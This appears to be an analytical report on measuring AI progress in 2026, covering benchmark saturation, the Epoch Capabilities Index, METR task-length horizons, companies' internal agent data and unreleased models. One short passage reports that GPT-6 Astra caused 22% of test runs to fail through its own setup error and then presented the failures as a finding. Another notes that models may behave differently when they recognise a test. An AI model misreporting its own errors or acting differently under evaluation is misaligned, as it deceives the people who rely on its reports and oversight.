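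It is less clear how common such errors are. The *AI Index* reports invalid-question rates from 2% to 42% on nine widely used tests. Its chart labels these numbers as precision among 50 questions, which suggests that they describe questions a screening method had already flagged as suspicious. If so, the rates for whole tests would be lower. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, from the AI research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, listed one of eight more benchmarks as verified and three as flawed, while too little information was public to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

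MMLU lasted about four years. The best language model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and leading models have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024. Newer tests have moved faster:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 13.4% at release, early 2025 | 44.7%, April 2026 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a real computer) | about 12% | 66.3%, within six points of people, in the 2026 *AI Index* |
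| SpireClimb (a strategy video game, base difficulty) | few wins, spring 2026 | 98% of runs, October 2026 |

Scores on the hardest tests of 2026 are also at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September, reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires models to explore and solve unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these results as the most that the tests can measure. The newsletter Latent Space gives a slightly lower FrontierMath score of 97.6%.

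Scores also depend on what counts as 100%. The *AI Index* puts the best 2025 result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, at close to 100% relative to a human baseline. The raw scores it lists for leading models that autumn were about 76% to 77%, so a reader who mixed up the scales would think the test had saturated when almost a quarter of the tasks remained unsolved.

When models saturate a test, its designers can often make it harder. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of *Slay the Spire*, the game behind SpireClimb, at the easiest setting but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The harder setting makes the test able to rank models again, but the result is no better at showing which of the two worlds we are in. Both camps in the debate over *AI 2027* expected existing benchmarks to saturate soon, so saturation is about equally likely in either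 world, which means its likelihood ratio is near 1.

### One scale from many tests

To follow progress beyond the range of any one test, Epoch combines about 50 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate of research feedback. The ECI uses the curve above with an extra number, α, for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

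A test with a high α separates models sharply within a narrow range of ability. One with a low α covers a wider range less sharply. Models that have taken more than one test provide the links between them. With α = 1 throughout, the method works like this:

1. Model X scores 88% on an easy test, so it is two units above that test's difficulty.
2. X scores 27% on a hard test, so it is one unit below that one. The hard test is therefore three units harder than the easy test.
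3. Model Y has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, one unit above its difficulty. Model Z has taken only the easy test and scores 50%, exactly at its difficulty.
4. Y is therefore four units more capable than Z, although they have no test in common.

Epoch chooses values for all the models and tests together so that they best fit the whole collection of scores. The index has no ceiling as long as people keep writing harder tests and enough models take both old and new ones.

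The index's scale is arbitrary. An early version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and the current one gives it 150. Scores also change after a model's release. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee put Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but by late October the scores were 169 and 166. These revisions are as large as the gap between the two models, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

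A single score also averages over fields that differ in strategic importance. In the same analysis, Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone worried about cyberweapons would learn more from a cybersecurity index than from the general one.

### Does a point always mean the same thing?

Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that a rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160.

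Suppose four models released a year apart score 140, 150, 160 and 170 on one scale. A second scale might score them 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a third 10, 16, 20 and 22. All three scales rank the models in the same order, but progress looks steady on the first, seems to speed up on the second and seems to slow down on the third. Ord's example of chess ratings is a real case of this problem.

The ECI's units come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that this holds across tests of chess puzzles, science and programming. Without the assumption, the data are enough to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

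Lewis then applies this to an apparent acceleration in 2024, visible in both the ECI and METR's measurements of task length. At the time, AI companies were introducing models trained to reason step by step, and researchers were writing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning. If the new tests suited the new models, part of the acceleration may have come from the change of tests. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. WeirdML, a long-range benchmark, also didn't show the acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because real acceleration could have produced the same pattern.

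The distortion could also run the other way. If designers respond to rapid progress with tests that cover an ever wider range of ability, an explosion in ability could look like a straight line. Averaging over more benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help, because designers choose all of them with current models in mind. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* also questions whether averaging would help.

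The best reply is to compare models by rank and date, which doesn't require the scale's units to be equal. Lewis accepts that higher scores usually indicate better models, and that the broad upward trend remains when a different curve is used. Rankings and dates are enough to measure how many months one developer trails another. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, for example, the best model with openly downloadable weights scored about as well in October 2026 as the top closed models had six to seven months earlier. Any change to the scale that preserves the ranking leaves that lag unchanged, so an increase from six months to 12 would be evidence of a widening lead.

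Lags are an imperfect measure because some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests, and an index of released models misses any growth in unreleased ones. A lag can also stay constant while the leader's advantage grows, if everyone speeds up, as in the earlier example of two developers three months apart. To detect acceleration, analysts would need to tie the index to something outside it, such as the time researchers save. Cunningham and colleagues attempt this by estimating the productivity gain from each extra point, but their estimate applies only where they measured it, since a point at 180 may raise productivity much more or much less than a point at 160.

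Epoch could test part of this dispute by recalculating the index using only benchmarks that existed before the models they score. If the 2024 acceleration disappeared, that would strongly support Lewis's explanation. If the acceleration remained, the choice of new tests would no longer explain it, though companies might still have trained their models for the older tests.

### High scores and dependable work

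Epoch also tested whether leading models could do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got one attempt at each task, without human help. It had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would receive.

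In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models by the share of items they met on a checklist of what Epoch expects from its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score, 65%, but only 100% would make a task safe to hand over. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

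In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the first two had the highest ECI scores of all, but that no model met the employee standard.

Like a long chain of steps, a checklist fails if any one item fails, so the average score can rise for a long time before anything changes in the workplace. For example, if a checklist had 20 items, a model with a 97% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 54% of the time, compared with 82% at 99%. The last few percentage points could therefore determine whether Epoch hands over a few tasks or most of them.

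Eleven tasks at one research organization are a small sample, and the way they were chosen makes the models look worse. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on much simpler tasks. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so this exam also favors tasks that AI gets wrong.

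Of the 18 models in the study, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and related variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

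Part of the drop is arithmetic, because even if errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. Whatever the cause, a user can't know in advance which answer will be wrong. *EarthRecord* (2026) found similar inconsistency in a more specialized field, the analysis of satellite images. Over three runs, each of the six leading models answered 5% to 12% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

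Each of the top five models succeeded in every family of questions on Humanity's First Exam when it had up to four chances. Whether that 100% or the 85.8% matters more depends on the task. Someone looking for a software vulnerability can discard a hundred failures and use one success, but a logistics officer who relies on an AI system for daily orders needs it to be right each time. Poor consistency is a reason to expect slow adoption in much of the economy, but it offers little reassurance about attacks that need to succeed only once.

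### When a company's own tests run out

AI companies use tests of research ability to decide whether a model could dangerously accelerate AI development. These tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that can't complete a short, clearly specified research task probably can't run a research program. Once a model passes, the result is ambiguous, because research also involves long projects and unclear goals that the tests leave out.

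Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The company reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. It also asked heavy users on its staff how much the model sped up their work, and the median answer was a factor of two. Such answers are hard to interpret, because programmers in an earlier METR experiment expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them about 20% slower.

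Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR published a review that called the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. METR also criticized how Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

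METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR had found limits to the model's abilities in its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field.

That reassurance took about three months to arrive, and each part of it will weaken as models improve. METR's task suite was itself close to the limit of what it could measure by then. The absence of public reports is evidence only if a company that had automated its research would probably disclose it. Heuer raised the same question about India's nuclear tests. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show progress earlier.

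The shift from tests to surveys is a serious loss for outsiders, who can repeat a benchmark but can't survey a company's staff. The company also chooses the questions and what to publish. Employees may exaggerate the value of their own product or fail to notice how it has changed their work. A survey can still be more informative than a saturated test, because people who use a model every day notice things the test no longer measures.

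### Two opposite errors

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any score less certain. Even when a model behaves as it normally would, its score can mislead in opposite directions, as GPT-6 Astra's results show.

Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, so a later model can improve on it by at most two points. OpenAI's October results on open problems came weeks after Astra's launch, and the remaining two points could not have shown that much progress. Analysts who mistook flat scores for a slowdown would underestimate the models, and in a weapon-like world they would lose time to prepare.

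In the same season, Astra met 65% of Epoch's requirements but also treated an error in its own setup as a discovery. Analysts who took its benchmark scores as proof that it could replace a research staff would have overestimated it. They might then have expected a rival with such a model to gain power much faster than its organizations could put the model to use.

Harder tests reduce the first error, and tests of real or repeated work reduce the second. But if the designers of such tests keep replacing the tasks that models master, the leading score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more and more of the work. An analyst would see the change only by counting the tasks removed from the test.

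## Can the length of tasks AI completes give early warning?

A test that measures the length of tasks an AI system can finish has no fixed ceiling, because someone can always write a longer task. METR built its best-known measure, the time horizon, on this idea. An AI agent is a system that works through a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running a program and reading the result. Its time horizon is the length of task it can finish with a given chance of success, usually reported for 50% or 80%. If horizons grow at a steady rate, and if analysts know what horizon would threaten the balance of power, they can estimate in advance when AI will reach it.

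### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result as a pass or a fail.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
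3. The AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, since the odds of success are even when t equals h. The exponent β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

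Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete a 15-minute task about 91% of the time and a 40-hour task about a third of the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Fortune (2026) made this mistake with similar data from OpenAI, writing of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", when OpenAI had sorted those tasks by the time a person would need.

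A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of a professional's work, because METR's experts come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelancer would, and probably need longer than someone who knows the project. Nor does a 50% horizon mean that AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with that last group.

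### The trend from March 2025 to November 2026

The length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially since METR's first measurements, which Kwa and colleagues published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Estimates of the growth rate have changed as the set of test tasks has changed.

| Date of estimate | 50% horizon of a leading model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7 months, 2019–2025 |
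| January 2026 | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months since 2023; 2.9 months since 2024 |
| November 2026 | about a 40-hour work week (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 months |

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. The new set lowered by 57% the estimated length of tasks that one version of GPT-4 can complete and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the estimated growth between them was steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

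The larger set was soon too easy. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so the strongest models had little left to fail. METR did not publish its next major update until November 20, so anyone who relied on the chart for warning had no dependable reading for six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown to about three and a half times their earlier length in that time.

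The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgment. In one, they designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time for them.

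The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 doesn't establish that AI is speeding up AI research. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the January estimate for the years since 2023 (131 days) but longer than the estimate for the years since 2024 (89 days). The January revision alone moved the since-2023 estimate by 34 days, more than the 21-day difference between that estimate and the November figure. To detect a real acceleration, METR would have to measure old and new models on the same tasks, and few tasks are hard enough to test the new models but still within the old models' abilities.

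Even at a constant rate, doubling every 3.6 months multiplies horizons by ten in a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an outside analysis of the January revision, predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### How accurate are the numbers?

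The horizon of any one model is uncertain; for Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) examined the sources of error in March and found that the choice of tasks mattered most. When it left out the tasks published online, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

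The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR calculated that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an estimated time is usually within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

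The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are and the true growth rate different from the estimate.

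The wide intervals are less of a problem for early warning than they seem. On an exponential trend, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts the predicted date of any later level by only 1.2 doubling times, or about four months.

A harder problem is that doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to METR's data instead of assuming that it does. Between about two and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, METR's assumption roughly held.

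The data came from the set of 228 tasks, so nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch at, say, 200 to 2,000 hours. If there is, a model that can manage a month-long project will soon be able to manage a year-long one, and horizons will jump without any change in the pace of research, a threshold effect that the earlier trend could not reveal.

### The date depends on the finish line

If the trend continues from 40 hours, task length will reach a work month (about 167 hours) after 2.1 doublings and a work year (about 2,000 hours) after 5.6. The table shows how long each would take from November 2026.

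| Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) | Ten work years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 4.3 months | 9 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 40 months | 63 months |

The timing also depends on the required reliability. If the 80% horizon stays between a quarter and a tenth of the 50% horizon, it reaches each level seven to 12 months after the 50% horizon does at the fastest pace of growth.

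At that pace, AI would complete month-long projects by the middle of 2027 and ten-year projects by the middle of 2029, so the time a government has left depends on which length it considers dangerous. Better measurements of current models would not settle that question, because the answer depends on what work produces a strategic advantage, how finely people can divide that work, and how much of it AI must do without help. An attacker who needs only a week-long intrusion into a power company may no longer have to wait.

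Even a careful forecast of the trend can be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of a work week is near the top of Cotra's January range.

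### Work inside OpenAI and Google

The most serious challenge to using the horizon as a warning comes from companies' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examined the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

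OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. By comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would complete about 83% of METR's roughly three-hour tasks.

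The author and investor Ramez Naam turned such records into horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the same companies' models, Naam estimated that METR's method would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. An estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google.

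The larger ratios are probably too high. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If the model's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of that, it would be four to ten hours, well below 26.7 hours. The conversion from index scores may have inflated the benchmark figure. But even four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so a large gap would remain.

Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and has roughly tripled since June. This growth would make the horizon less useful as an indicator than the size of the gap would, because a changing delay is much harder to plan around than a constant one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If real work always followed the benchmark by 18 months, METR's chart would be an excellent early warning, since it would show each level of ability that long before it mattered.

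Part of the growth in the gap may come from the choice of 80%. A rough check is to fit METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at hard tasks but not much more reliable on easy ones. This calculation is crude because it uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% values lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. Still, it suggests that in-house progress at 50% is somewhat slower than METR's trend but broadly similar.

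### Can the gap be an artifact?

Naam's critics suggested that some tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or to use a file it cannot open. METR checks its tasks for such errors, so they affect its measurements less.

Horizons measured at high reliability levels are very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one task in five were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, and its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Removing that fifth from the October figures would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and cut the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

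The choice of tasks could also distort the trend. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's software may need two hours for work that would take METR's contractor a day, so the same task would count as short in one dataset and long in the other.

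Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. Anthropic has not published comparable records, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, is too heavily redacted to supply them. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic's agents would need a lead of about 18 months over OpenAI's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models score nearly the same on Epoch's index, so such a lead would have to come from Anthropic's unreleased models or from much better ways of using its models.

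Some of the gap is surely real. METR found earlier that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Hong found the same kind of shortfall when Epoch tried agents on its own staff's work.

When failures do little harm, however, an agent that completes 46% of half-day tasks still saves a lot of time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day. This is weak evidence of value because the company pays, but such spending would be strange if the tool seldom worked.

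### Why forecasters added other measures

The AI Futures Project once relied on METR's chart more than on any other evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project calling the chart's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The project used horizons, the lengths of tasks AI can complete, to predict when an *automated coder* would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

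Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially as developers put more computing power and better methods into their models, and different answers led to vastly different dates. The forecasters therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the uplift that AI gives those companies' software engineers.

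Extrapolating uplift became their preferred method. In its simplest version, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

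The choice of threshold matters less here than it does with horizons. If an automated coder requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it arrives less than four months later. The starting uplift matters much more. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. The wait is 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4.

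All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the preferred method now depends on staff surveys, which a company could stop running if it wanted to hide its progress.

### What a horizon implies about power

Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete does little to distinguish weapon-like AI from general-purpose AI, because both camps can accept it. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to diffuse slowly, welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

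A stall would be more informative. If horizons stayed at 40 hours for a year, even though the tests included longer tasks, it would be much harder to believe that AI was about to run whole research programs by itself. Short horizons can also rule out some dangers, as they did in 2023, when GPT-4 could manage only tasks of about four minutes.

Results on tasks that test judgment may be more informative than the main trend. Choosing a research direction is one of the jobs that could hold back automated research, so if AI quickly went from "borderline" to dependable at it, that would remove an important reason to expect a bottleneck. METR would need many more such tasks, and people to grade them, to detect this change early.

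Horizons also don't measure how many tasks AI can do at once. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time. An AI system with a one-day horizon could search thousands of programs for vulnerabilities in parallel. Its owner could gain considerable power by running more copies, and a government that tracked only the horizon would miss the change. In August, OpenAI's research organization was already using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday.

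Horizons also don't show how decisive a contest would be or how much an army's strength depends on AI rather than on trained staff and factories. They could help measure one developer's lead over another, in months, if METR tested every important model promptly, but METR doesn't promise to do so. Its page lists several notable models without a horizon, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also adds a result to the chart only after the model is public.

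## How far ahead of the public models are the unreleased ones?

METR's chart of task lengths omits the models that AI companies haven't released. The further ahead those models are, the more the chart understates what AI can do.

### Why companies use their best models first

Once a new model works, its developer's staff can use it within days to write code, generate training data and run experiments. Before selling it, the company must also test it for misuse, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve customers.

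Some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that Model 2 may be specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic may worry that it could do harm or help rivals.

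Caution about safety can also delay a release. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that summer because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. A developer that is more careful about releases therefore leaves outsiders with older evidence, even if it has nothing to hide.

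### Time, ability and computing power

A company's private advantage has three parts: how long it uses a model before release, how much better that model is than the public ones, and how much computing power the company can spend on running it.

Outsiders can seldom measure how long a company has a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of code contributed per employee that marks when Claude Mythos Preview became available internally and when it was released in spring 2026. Model 2 has no release date to compare. The report disclosing it was published on August 14 but covered events only up to July 15, so the public's information about the company was already a month old. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May was also unreleased at the time.

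When progress speeds up, the same delay in release puts unreleased models further ahead of public ones. Anthropic reported that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, a model held back for two months would be 2.3 points ahead of the public ones, and at 1.9 times that pace, the lead would be 4.3 points.

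The size of the gap also depends on the test. Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on CoBench, where models look for the root causes of problems Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 found 62.8% of the causes and Mythos 5 found 50.3%, so Model 2 failed about a quarter less often. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

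The CoBench result probably exaggerates the difference. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, and both newer models would probably have solved most of those too. Mythos 5 also scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, which found 54.8% of the causes, so a difference of a few points may not reflect general ability. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Still, a company that wants to speed up its own research has reason to train a model for that work, and a general index would understate how good such a model is at it.

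The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is loose but not absurd, since OpenAI's heaviest users run up $23,000 a day, about 35,000 times the daily cost of a $20 monthly subscription. An outside company with enough money could buy a similar amount of work from a public model, so this advantage comes partly from wealth.

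More computing power can make the same model far more capable. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and over 99.9% in 1,000. Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognize the correct answer, as in mathematics or the search for software vulnerabilities. Better scaffolding, the software that directs a model's work and gives it tools, can also raise performance. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that fairly simple improvements to scaffolding would make models significantly more useful than they were in ordinary public use.

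### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

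*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. To place an unreleased model on the same timeline as public models, it used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to the model.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
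| The same comparison under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

If the 1.9 figure is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at its earlier pace. The overall judgment compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

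METR is much less sure that AI caused the acceleration. It calls the 80% a guess and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling (on a logarithmic scale), AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for an overall speedup of 1.3, and 2.4 for a speedup of 3.

For now, AI is speeding up work that people direct. METR found that models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported early signs of this.

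### A single jump or a faster pace?

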